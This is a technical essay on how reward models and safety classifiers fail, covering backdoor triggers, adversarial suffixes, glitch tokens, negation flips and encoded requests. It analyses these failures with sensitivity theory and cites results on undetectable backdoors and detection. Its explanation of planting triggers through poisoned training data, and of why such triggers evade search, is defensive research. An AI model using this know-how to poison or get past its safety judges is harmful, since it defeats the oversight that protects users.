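# Which failures of reward models and safety classifiers are sharp, and under which measure of distance

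## Learned judges, five ways they fail and four ways to measure closeness

Reward models and safety classifiers are neural networks that judge text in place of people. A reward model gives a text a numerical score for how good it is, and developers use these scores to train language models. A safety classifier labels a text, usually as "safe" or "unsafe", and developers use it to screen what users send to a language model and what the model sends back. Both are learned judges (judges, for short) because their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote.

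A judge can get one text right and a closely related text wrong. The second text may differ only by a single word, a string of junk at the end, or the language it is written in. Such a failure is sharp if the two texts are close, so its sharpness depends on the measure of distance. Sentences that differ by one word can have opposite meanings, and sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. A pair of texts can therefore be close under one measure and far apart under another.

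### What a judge computes

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe a reward model as a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, a stand-in for how much people would prefer that response. The training data are comparisons. For a prompt x, people look at two responses and mark the one they prefer, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The network then learns a score r(x, y) that fits those choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that one side wins:

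P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / (exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the two scores are equal, the chance is 0.5. If the preferred response leads by 2, it is about 0.88. Training minimises −log P over all the comparisons, which pushes preferred responses up and rejected ones down. The size of each push depends on the factor 1 − σ(gap), so a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a margin of 2 pulls with a weight of 0.12, and a pair on which it is undecided with a weight of 0.5.

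For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an existing language model, and trained the result on human comparisons with this formula.

The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A reward of 3.1 is therefore neither right nor wrong on its own. A reward model makes an error when it ranks a pair in the wrong order, or when its score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off set by a developer.

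A judge is wrong when its verdict differs from the true label, which is the verdict it was meant to give. For reward models, the true label is something of an idealisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference data are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The examples below use texts on which all annotators would agree.

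Safety classifiers have a simpler output. They take user prompts and model responses, apply a list of risk categories, and return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" (*TRACE*, 2026). The definitions of these labels can be very short. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a prompt is unsafe if it "requests or encourages harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions", and safe if it does not request any. A developer can run the same classifier twice, once on the prompt before the language model answers and once on the answer. *EduZone* (2026) did this with several classifiers. One of them gives a score for each safety policy, and *EduZone* marked a text unsafe if any score exceeded 0.5.

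Because of that cut-off, the label can flip when the score only moves from 0.49 to 0.51, and stay the same when the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Anyone who claims that a judge "jumps" should therefore say whether the score or the label jumps. Below, f(x) is the label a judge gives to text x, +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. The same notation applies to a reward model once it has a cut-off.

### From text to activations

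Before a judge of this kind processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The most common way to choose that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. It starts from single characters (in practice, bytes), finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large sample of text, merges them into one new item, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. This usually produces a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 items, though some reward models have larger ones. Christian and colleagues worked with vocabularies of about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, which include fragments of code, emoji and control tokens as well as ordinary words.

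Tokenizers sometimes split text in unexpected places. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, encodes "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence but "Anyhow" as two at the start of one. The vocabulary is also fixed before the model is trained, so it can contain tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data.

Each token in the vocabulary has a numeric id, and the model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each id. A text of N tokens becomes a table with N rows, one embedding per row (Wollowski's lecture slides *Transformers*, 2024). Nearly all current language models, and the judges that developers build from them, are transformers, which pass this table through a stack of layers. Slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe each token's row as a stream that every layer adds to. Within a layer, the attention part moves information from one token's stream to another's,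 and the feed-forward part processes each token separately.

The activation of a token at layer ℓ is the vector in its stream after that layer. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears (leaving aside any marking of its position), but its activation depends on the surrounding text, so the activation of "nuts" can differ between "free of nuts" and "full of nuts". After the last layer, a reward model usually computes the reward from the final token's activation h with a linear formula, r = w·h + b, where the vector w and the number b come from training.

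### The five failures

Suppose a judge labels menu lines as safe or unsafe for a diner with a nut allergy. It correctly labels "The cake contains nuts" as unsafe.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that someone planted during training to make the judge go wrong in a chosen way. Suppose someone with access to the training data slips in lines containing the word "marigold", all labelled safe. The trained judge works normally on other lines, but it labels "The marigold cake contains nuts" safe.

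An attacker can find an adversarial suffix without access to the training data. An automated search tries strings until one of them, added to the end of "The cake contains nuts", changes the label to safe. The string may look like gibberish to a person, and no developer planted it.

Glitch tokens, or under-trained tokens, arise by accident. For example, a supplier's product code might appear often enough in the sample used to build the tokenizer to become a single token, but almost never in the model's training text. Training would then barely adjust the token's embedding, so the judge may give any label to a menu line that contains the code.

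In a negation flip, a small edit reverses the true label, but the judge's verdict doesn't change. For example, "The cake is free of nuts" is safe. Adding "not" before "free" describes a cake that could put a diner with a nut allergy in hospital, yet the judge still returns "safe".

A cipher-encoded request has been rewritten in a code, an encoding or another language, which keeps its meaning but changes nearly all its tokens. "El pastel contiene nueces" means the same as the English line, but a judge trained mostly on English might label it safe. Translation can also change the number of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give a recipe sentence that takes 18 tokens in English and 33 in Spanish, partly because the tokenizer breaks up basic Spanish words such as "nuez" (nut).

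Each failure has a counterpart, a related text that the judge gets right. For a trigger or a suffix, the counterpart is the same line without the addition. For a glitch token, it is the same line with an ordinary word in the token's place. For a negation flip, it is the line without "not", and for an encoded request, it is the request in plain English.

### The four measures

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Since many sequences of edits lead from one text to another, the definition takes the shortest. Jurafsky and Martin show how to compute it by filling in a table. The cell in row i and column j holds D(i, j), the distance between the first i units of one text and the first j units of the other. The top row and the left-hand column simply count 0, 1, 2 and so on, because turning nothing into j units takes j insertions.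 For every other cell, compare unit i of the first text with unit j of the second. If they match, the cell copies its diagonal neighbour above and to the left. If they differ,

D(i, j) = 1 + min(above, left, diagonal),

where a step from the cell above stands for a deletion, one from the left for an insertion and one along the diagonal for a substitution. The bottom right-hand corner of the table holds the answer. (Some versions charge 2 for a substitution, since it amounts to a deletion plus an insertion. "Intention" and "execution" are 5 apart at the first price and 8 at the second. Here a substitution costs 1.) The units can be characters or tokens, and the choice makes a difference. Changing "nuts" to "oats" takes two edits in characters but only one in tokens, if each word is a single token.

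Embedding distance between two tokens a and b, with embedding vectors e(a) and e(b), is either the length of the difference, ‖e(a) − e(b)‖, or the cosine distance, 1 − e(a)·e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖), which depends only on direction. Comparing whole sentences requires one vector per sentence. The simplest method averages the token embeddings; another uses a separate model trained to produce sentence vectors. Two tokens may have embeddings far apart while the sentences around them have nearly the same average, because changing one token in forty moves the average very little. Averaging also discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are at distance zero.

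Sensitivity comes from the mathematics of Boolean functions, whose inputs are strings of yes/no values. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, carried it over to text. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the input x with its i-th value flipped. The sensitivity of f at x is

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x).

The count ranges from 0 to n for an input with n positions. Average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ inputs, or over a stated distribution of inputs.

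A position in a sentence can hold many different words, so it has no single flipped value. Hahn and colleagues use a variance instead. They hold every other word fixed, sample plausible words for position i, and take the variance of f over the resulting sentences. The sensitivity at x is the sum of these variances over all positions. If f is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, the variance is 1, which matches the original count. An implausible replacement contributes almost nothing because it is almost never sampled.

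Sometimes the verdict flips only when several words change together. In the film-review line "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", swapping any one adjective for another that fits beside its neighbours leaves the line positive, but replacing the whole phrase can make it negative. Block sensitivity, which allows for this, is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of positions such that changing any one group alone flips the verdict.

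Sensitivity counts how many of the smallest possible edits to a given text change a function's output. "Sharp" therefore means a high count under this measure, but a small distance under the other three. A text can be one edit away from a disastrous failure and still have a sensitivity of 1, if no other single edit changes the output.

Internal-representation distance is the distance between the activations that two texts produce at a stated layer:

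d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, with both activations taken at layer ℓ.

Texts of different lengths have different numbers of activations, so one must choose either the final token's activations or an average over tokens. One must also choose which network's activations to use, because the judge and the language model it guards each produce their own for the same text.

For a reward model, this distance has a fixed link to the score at the last layer. Since r = w·h + b, the gap between two rewards is w·(h − h′), and so

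|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

If the reward jumps, the last activation must have moved by at least the size of the jump divided by ‖w‖. But the activation can move a long way without changing the reward, if it moves at right angles to w.

### How wide a failure is

The distance to the counterpart measures how close the judge was to being right. A failure also has a width, which is how far the failing text can be changed before the judge is right again. Under a measure d, the shortest way out of a failing text x′ is the smallest d(x′, z) over all texts z that have the same true label as x′ and that the judge gets right. The label must stay the same because an edit that changes it can make the judge correct without changing the judge's answer. If the judge always answers "safe", for example, taking the nuts out of the cake makes that answer correct.

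For every failure except the negation flip, the counterpart has the same true label as the failing text, so it is a candidate for z. The shortest way out is therefore at most the distance to the counterpart, and it can be much shorter. For example, a twenty-token adversarial suffix puts the failing text twenty edits from the bare line, but if replacing one token in the suffix breaks the attack, the shortest way out is one edit.

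Width also depends on which part of the text changes. Deleting "marigold" from the menu line is enough for the judge to recover. If "marigold" stays, the judge still fails even when the cake becomes a tart, the nuts become almonds and the sentence becomes a paragraph. The failure is one edit wide in one direction and practically unbounded in the others, so a width figure means little without the kind of edit used to measure it. With a negation flip, the counterpart doesn't show where the failure ends, because its true label is the opposite one, so the width is how much rephrasing "The cake is not free of nuts" needs before the judge labels it unsafe.

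### Judge, truth and error

So far "sharp" has described failures, but a failure involves three functions, and any of them can jump between two nearby texts. The judge's verdict f(x) and the true label g(x) are each +1 or −1. Their product, the error function e(x) = f(x)·g(x), is +1 where the judge is right and −1 where it is wrong.

From x to x′, the product changes sign exactly when either the judge or the truth flips, but not both. If both flip, the judge has followed the truth, as it should. An error can therefore appear in two ways. A judge is over-sharp if it flips where the truth does not, as with a trigger, since the marigold cake has just as many nuts in it. Suffixes, glitch tokens and ciphers are like triggers in this respect, because none of them changes the true label. A judge is over-smooth if it stays the same where the truth flips, as with a negation. Whether fixing one fault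 worsens the other has to be tested by experiment.

A small case shows the three functions coming apart. Take the sentence "The (marigold) cake is (not) free of nuts (today)", where each word in brackets may be present or absent. That makes three yes/no positions and eight sentences, and the true label depends on "not" alone. At the input "The cake is not free of nuts", the sensitivities of three imaginary judges are these:

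| Judge | Sensitivity of the judge | Sensitivity of the truth | Sensitivity of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct unless "marigold" is present, then always "safe" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "safe", with or without "not" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two faulty judges have the same value in the last column, but in the first column one is higher than the correct judge and the other is lower. A search for jumps in a judge's output would find the trigger, along with every correct jump, but would never find the negation flip. The counts also depend on the starting sentence. For "The cake is free of nuts", the word "marigold" adds nothing to the second judge's sensitivity, because that judge already returns "safe".

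The distinction predates the current judges, and its formal version comes from work on images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from an input x that a classifier labels correctly and considers inputs within a distance ε of it. A sensitivity adversarial example is a nearby input on which the classifier's label changes and the true label is assumed not to. An invariance adversarial example is a nearby input on which the true label changes but the classifier's does not. The paper's example of the second kind is a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a variant without the classifier, sorting the neighbours of x into those that keep the true label and those that flip it. A judge that is right about x can be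 over-sharp only in the first set and over-smooth only in the second.

An ideal measure of distance would place any two texts with the same true label closer together than any two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone who had such a measure could take one text that is certainly safe and one that is certainly unsafe, then label every new text correctly by giving it the label of the nearer one. They would not need the judge, so in practice people use imperfect measures, and each of the four above is imperfect in a different way.

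### One pair of texts under all four

In this example, a judge returns "safe" for both the counterpart, "The cake is free of nuts.", and the failing text, "The cake is not free of nuts." If each word and each full stop is one token, the sentences have seven and eight tokens.

The edit distance is 1 in tokens and 4 in characters, three letters and a space.

Token embedding distance can't be calculated for this edit because "not" is inserted and doesn't replace another token. If the edit had changed "free" to "full", it would be the distance between those two embeddings. Sentence embedding distance can be calculated by comparing the average token embeddings before and after the edit. If m is the average embedding of the seven original tokens and v is the embedding of "not", the new average is (7m + v)/8, and the distance between the averages is ‖v − m‖/8. With made-up vectors m = (0.2, 0.4)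 and v = (−0.6, 1.0), ‖v − m‖ is 1 and the sentences are 0.125 apart. Adding the same "not" to a 99-token text with the same average would move the sentence vector by 0.01.

In the sensitivity count, the position of "not" adds 0 for the judge, 1 for the truth and 1 for the error.

For the distance inside the judge, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge is a reward model with a cut-off and that its last activation is (3.0, 1.0) for the first sentence and (3.0, 2.5) for the second. The activations are 1.5 apart. If w is (1, 0) and b is 0, both sentences get a reward of 3.0, because the "not" moves the activation only at right angles to w, which doesn't change the reward.

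A text one edit away is plainly close. Whether a distance of 0.125 or 1.5 is close depends on how far apart texts usually are in the same space, which varies by model and layer. A fair test would compare the 1.5 with the distance between two harmless rewordings of the same menu line, and with the distance between two lines picked at random.

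## Mathematical results on Boolean sensitivity and rare triggers

A backdoor trigger can be written as a simple Boolean function, and a short calculation gives an average sensitivity close to zero. One edit can switch the judge from right to wrong, but so few inputs are one edit away from the trigger that they add little to the average.

### The average sensitivity of a trigger

Suppose a text is a row of n bits. A backdoored judge returns "safe" (+1) if k particular bits all have the values that the attacker chose, and "unsafe" (−1) otherwise. Suppose also that every text is in truth unsafe, so that each "safe" is an error. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, there are three cases:

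- All k trigger bits are right. This holds for a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs. Flipping any of the k bits changes the verdict, so the sensitivity is k.
- Exactly one trigger bit is wrong. This holds for a fraction k · 2⁻ᵏ of inputs. Only correcting that bit changes the verdict, so the sensitivity is 1.
- Two or more trigger bits are wrong. No single flip completes the trigger, so the sensitivity is 0.

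The average is therefore

k · 2⁻ᵏ + 1 · k · 2⁻ᵏ = k · 2¹⁻ᵏ.

For k = 10 this is 20/1,024, or about 0.02. The length n has dropped out, because bits outside the trigger never change anything.

That number needs something to compare it with. Parity returns +1 if the number of 1s is even, majority returns +1 if more than half the bits are 1, and FIRST returns the first bit. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use all three as examples. On ten bits the values are:

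| Function | Average sensitivity | Share of inputs with sensitivity 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 10 | 0% |
| Majority | 2.46 | 55% |
| FIRST | 1 | 0% |
| Ten-bit trigger | 0.02 | 98.9% |

If a failure affects a fraction ε of n-bit inputs, the average sensitivity of the error function is at most 2nε, whatever form the trigger takes. This is because each affected input has at most n neighbours at which the error disappears, and each such pair is counted twice, once from each input. For a failure that affects one in a million 100-bit inputs, the average sensitivity is at most 0.0002. The same bound applies to a suffix or a glitch token that is equally rare among random inputs.

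### One trigger word in a hundred

Suppose each text has 100 words chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the judge returns "safe" whenever "marigold" appears. For words rather than bits, sensitivity is the sum, over all positions, of the verdict's variance when the word at that position is replaced, here with one chosen uniformly at random.

Changing the word at one position doesn't change the verdict if one of the other 99 words is already "marigold", which happens in about 0.2% of cases. In the rest, the verdict is +1 with probability p = 1/50,000 and −1 otherwise, so its variance is 4p(1 − p), or about 0.00008. Adding up the variances for all 100 positions gives an average sensitivity of about 0.008.

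If we instead count every position where some replacement would flip the verdict, however unlikely that replacement is, the same judge's average sensitivity rises from 0.008 to almost the maximum of 100. In a text without "marigold", all 100 positions count because the word works anywhere. The higher figure fits an attacker, who can type the word at will, and the lower one fits someone who writes at random.

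### High frequency, little weight

The Fourier expansion of a Boolean function shows why a trigger described as a "high-frequency" feature of a judge need not have high average sensitivity, although people sometimes infer that it must.

Write each bit as +1 or −1, with +1 for the value the trigger needs. For a set P of positions, let χ_P(x) be the product of the bits in P. This product changes sign whenever any one of its bits flips, so products of many bits are the high frequencies. Every function on n bits is a weighted sum of such products, f(x) = Σ λ_P χ_P(x). If f is always +1 or −1, the squares λ_P² add up to 1, and each square is the weight that f puts on that product. As Hahn and Rofin point out, average sensitivity is a summary of these weights:

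average sensitivity = Σ λ_P² · |P|,

where |P| is the number of bits in P. Parity on ten bits is a single product of ten bits with weight 1, which gives 10.

A two-bit trigger is small enough to expand in full:

f = −1 + 2 · (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

All four weights are ¼, so the formula gives ¼ + ¼ + 2 · ¼ = 1, which agrees with k · 2¹⁻ᵏ. For ten bits, the same multiplication yields a constant and 1,023 products, which range from single bits to the product of all ten. Each product has a coefficient of 1/512, and their average size is 5 bits. The constant has 99.6% of the weight, so the products' weights add up to only 0.0039. Multiplying 0.0039 by 5 gives 0.02, which also agrees with k · 2¹⁻ᵏ.

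Majority on ten bits has a lower average frequency than the trigger, about 2.6, but its non-constant products have a total weight of 0.94, and its average sensitivity is 126 times the trigger's. Average sensitivity depends on both frequency and weight. The trigger is less sensitive despite its higher frequency because a rare trigger has almost no weight on non-constant products.

### Stacked negations as a small parity

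Negation produces parity in ordinary sentences. Suppose a writer can insert a negation in three places in "The cake is free of nuts", for example "It is false that" at the front. Each negation reverses the true label, so the label depends on whether the number of negations is even. The label is therefore the parity of three bits, and it has a sensitivity of 3 at all eight sentences.

A judge that ignores negation has a sensitivity of 0 and gets four of the eight sentences wrong. A slightly better judge returns "unsafe" as soon as it finds any negation. It errs only on the three sentences with exactly two negations. This judge is itself a three-bit trigger function, since it returns "safe" only when all three negations are absent, and its average sensitivity is 3 · 2⁻² = 0.75. Both judges are over-smooth here. (Paired-text tests show how far actual models behave like either of them.)

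### Weighting changes by how likely they are

Uniformly random words are nothing like a menu, which is why Hahn and colleagues sample replacements according to how likely they are. Their version of block sensitivity applies the same variance to whole groups of words. For a group P of positions, they define

s(f, x, P) = the variance of f over texts that match x outside P.

The block sensitivity of f at x is the largest total you can get by dividing x into separate groups and adding up their values.

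This measure is close to zero for a rare trigger. Suppose the language model assigns "marigold" a probability of one in a million at each position of a twenty-word menu line. Each position then contributes 4 · 10⁻⁶, and the whole line contributes 0.00008. Using larger groups of words doesn't help, because a group of five has only about five chances to include "marigold".

The value also stays near zero when the line already contains the trigger. Resampling the position of "marigold" almost always produces another word, so nearly all the sampled lines get the verdict "unsafe" and the variance is tiny. Resampling any other position leaves "marigold" in place, so all the verdicts are "safe" and the variance is zero. The simple count of flips would give this line a sensitivity of 1, because deleting or replacing "marigold" changes the verdict. The variance doesn't reflect that change because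 it measures how much the sampled lines' verdicts differ from one another, not from the original line's verdict.

A trigger that fits its surroundings would contribute more to sensitivity. On a menu that lists edible flowers, "marigold" might have a 1% chance of appearing in the right slot, which contributes 0.04. A common word such as "not", with a 10% chance, contributes up to 0.36 if it reverses the label.

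Hahn and colleagues deliberately distinguish their measure from adversarial brittleness. A model is brittle in this sense when its output changes on some neighbours of a text, possibly very unnatural ones, even though the true label stays the same. High block sensitivity means that many of a text's natural neighbours have a different true label. It measures how hard a task is and does not cover an attacker who types unnatural text on purpose.

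They estimated it for 15 language tasks, using at least 150 inputs for most of them. The language model XLNet generated ten replacements for each group of words, and a second model that performed well on the task, usually RoBERTa, labelled the resulting texts in place of true labels. Long texts have too many groups to try them all, so they tried runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and some larger combinations, which makes their figures lower bounds.

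Simple classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, mostly scored below 3. The review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, while "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88 because changes at three separate places can turn it negative. The highest averages came from tasks that need some reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another. In one such example, about Steve Jobs and Apple, the models found five separate places where a change could flip the answer.

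High-sensitivity tasks were also harder for simple models. Across tasks, the correlation between average block sensitivity and the improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time. Hahn and colleagues found no correlation (−0.05) for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on large amounts of general text. They also had people relabel the samples for 60 film reviews and 30 inference problems. The sensitivities computed from human labels correlated with the original ones at 0.85 and 0.91, respectively, so the difference between the tasks isn't merely due to quirks of RoBERTa.

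The survey did not include safety labelling. If deciding whether a request is harmful is like deciding whether a review is positive, a safety classifier has to learn a fairly smooth function. A reward model that has to check whether a response follows from its premises probably has to learn a function more like those in the inference tasks.

### Transformers favour low sensitivity

The results so far concern the sensitivity of mathematically defined functions and don't establish whether a judge is likely to learn such functions. There is good evidence that transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity.

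Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) provide the experimental case in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They gave networks random weights and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity far more often than LSTMs did. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and transformers had somewhat lower sensitivity than LSTMs. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose gradually in both during training, but it was much lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs once the networks had fitted every label.

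In the same work, transformers given 30,000 examples failed to learn parity on 40 bits, which LSTMs learned easily. But when parity depended on only four of the 40 bits, the transformers learned it almost perfectly, even with 5% to 20% of the training labels corrupted. They failed again with five relevant bits out of 100. In principle, transformers could therefore learn to handle a short stack of negations, though the relevant bits had fixed positions in the experiment, and a negation can appear anywhere in a sentence.

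Hahn and Rofin supply a mathematical reason. Attention averages over the n tokens of an input, so flipping one bit moves the average by something like 1/n. If every bit is to matter, as in parity, the network has to magnify these tiny differences. It can do so through large weights or through layer normalisation, a step that divides an activation by its own spread and so enlarges small differences when the spread is small. Such magnification is fragile. Their Theorem 6 concerns the average squared change in a transformer's output when someone nudges all its weights slightly in a random direction. For a network with outputs of ±1 and long inputs, this change is at least

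(average sensitivity) / n − (a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider).

For parity, the first term is n/n = 1, however small the change to the weights. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits in a very steep, narrow minimum of the training loss, and slightly different weights compute something else. The term is 1/n for FIRST, roughly 1/√n for majority, and 0.02/n for the ten-bit trigger. These all go to zero as n grows, so the theorem predicts no steep minimum for them.

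Hahn and Rofin checked this on transformers trained with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The steepness grew with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for majority, FIRST and the mean of the bits. It also stayed low when the network could output the running parity after each bit, even for inputs of around 300 bits, because each step then depends on only a few values. A judge that writes out its reasoning could handle stacked negations the same way, one at a time.

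Average sensitivity doesn't explain everything, however. FIRST and a parity of a few bits have low averages, and yet no input of theirs has sensitivity 0. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at the number of such inputs. They prove that a transformer with random weights has, with probability 1, at least

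N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity 0 once the input length N is large enough, where D is the width of the network and L the number of layers. A function with fewer such inputs takes up zero volume in the space of possible weights. Kövér and colleagues call these functions unlearnable at long lengths. That takes a further step from random weights to trained ones, which they support with experiments and with other theoretical work on how starting weights constrain the outcome.

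The guarantee applies only to long inputs. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, the formula gives about N⁵⁹. That exceeds the total number of N-bit strings until N reaches about 535, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter inputs.

### Why this bias leaves room for triggers

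The bias concerns the judge's verdict f, not the error function, which records where the judge fails. The error function flips only where the verdict or the truth flips, so its average sensitivity is at most the sum of theirs.

Suppose the true label is smooth, as it is when most words in a menu line have nothing to do with nuts. If the judge is also smooth, its error must be fairly smooth too. The error could appear and disappear with nearly every edit only if the judge resembled a parity function, which is hard for transformers to learn. The bias toward smooth functions therefore makes the judge less likely to add erratic errors of its own.

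A preference for smooth functions does not protect against highly sensitive errors when the truth itself is a parity. If a judge ignores three stacked negations, its error has the same sensitivity as the truth, which is 3. In this case, the preference makes the error more likely.

A trigger needs very little sensitivity. A judge could contain 51 separate ten-bit triggers and still have an average sensitivity no higher than FIRST, or about 26,000 triggers of twenty bits each. The count of zero-sensitivity inputs doesn't exclude triggers either. For a ten-bit trigger, 98.9% of inputs have sensitivity 0, a number that grows exponentially with length and eventually overtakes any fixed power of N. (A one-bit trigger at a fixed position is the exception. It is the same function as FIRST, up to the choice of position.)

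A trigger can also be much more common in training data than among random strings. A judge that misses a ten-bit trigger has a mean squared error of only 0.0039 on uniform inputs, so learning the trigger would barely reduce the loss in ordinary training. If an attacker puts the trigger into 1% of the training texts, the error from missing it rises to 0.04, about ten times as much. The transformers in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments could largely ignore random wrong labels, but the wrong labels in a backdoor attack all follow one simple rule. Low sensitivity doesn't create a trigger by itself, so someone still has to plant one, or the data has to contain one by accident.

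Layer normalisation usually adds a small positive constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, no transformer can compute any non-constant Boolean function with a fixed margin of confidence at arbitrarily long lengths. Taken literally, this rules out even a judge that checks for the trigger word "nuts". The result concerns the limit of infinite length, so it can't explain why one failure occurs in practice and another does not.

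These theorems may not carry over to real text for other reasons too. They average over uniformly random bit strings, and almost every uniformly random string of words is gibberish, so a judge could behave terribly on all normal English and barely change the average. They also flip bits in inputs of fixed length, whereas adding "not" makes a sentence longer. Both sets of theorems are about transformer encoders, in which the processing of each token can depend on later tokens. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for decoders, the design behind most current language models. Developers also build judges from pretrained networks, and Hahn and colleagues conjecture that pretraining already supplies high-sensitivity operations. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers consistently learned low-sensitivity functions on bit strings but did not do so consistently on two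 sets of film reviews.

### Searching for a trigger with random queries

Low average sensitivity has a direct cost for anyone who looks for a trigger by trial and error. Suppose a tester appends random tokens to "The cake contains nuts", which the judge should always call unsafe, and waits for a "safe". If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. For a trigger phrase of k consecutive tokens, anywhere among n random tokens from a vocabulary of V, this comes to roughly

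Vᵏ / (n − k + 1).

With V = 50,000 and n = 100:

| Length of the trigger phrase | Expected number of texts | Time at 1,000 texts per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 500 | half a second |
| 2 tokens | 25 million | 7 hours |
| 3 tokens | 1.3 trillion | 40 years |

A tester who wants a 95% chance of success needs about three times as many texts. Single-token triggers take few texts to find, and there are better methods than random sampling. For example, 500 texts of 100 tokens each, with no token repeated, cover the whole vocabulary. Each further token in the trigger multiplies the number of texts needed by about 50,000.

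Clever guessing doesn't help much against such an exact trigger if the tester sees only labels. A text with two of the three trigger tokens gets the same "unsafe" label as a text with none, so the tester can't tell that the search is getting closer. A reward model's numerical score might rise before the verdict flips, which could guide the search. Planted triggers may also tolerate some variation, and every variant that works lowers the expected number of guesses. Experiments with planted triggers measure how much it falls.

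### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

A tester who has the judge's weights can use more than random queries to look for backdoors. But under assumptions from cryptography, some backdoors provably can't be found even with the weights.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to build a backdoor into any machine learning model. The holder of a secret key can produce a short code, called a signature, for any message. Anyone can check a signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds this check to the model, which then gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a valid signature. As long as signatures are hard to forge, a defender who can only query the backdoored model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original.

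They also prove a stronger result, in which the defender can inspect the architecture, weights and training data and still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof covers only certain algorithms that learn from random features, where the attacker tampers with the random numbers. It does not cover transformers trained in the usual way.

Both results concern a defender who has to examine a model before anyone uses the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to flag the trigger when it arrives. They define a game:

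1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could pick it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

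With unlimited computing power, the highest confidence the defender can achieve is about 1 − VC · ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given class can label in every possible way. The defender collects the function's outputs on random inputs, uses them to predict what the clean function would return on the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the actual output, the input is probably a trigger.

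A rarer trigger helps this defender because the altered inputs are less likely to contaminate the samples, whereas it only lengthens the search for a tester who uses random queries. However, the guarantee is meaningful only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and VC is enormous for a large neural network.

Detecting backdoors is harder with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that efficient detection is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also show that efficient detection is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if certain cryptographic tools exist. The main one is indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of similar size that compute the same function. The impossibility result is a worst case over a very broad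 class, so it rules out an efficient method that catches every backdoor, but not one that catches the backdoors people plant in reward models.

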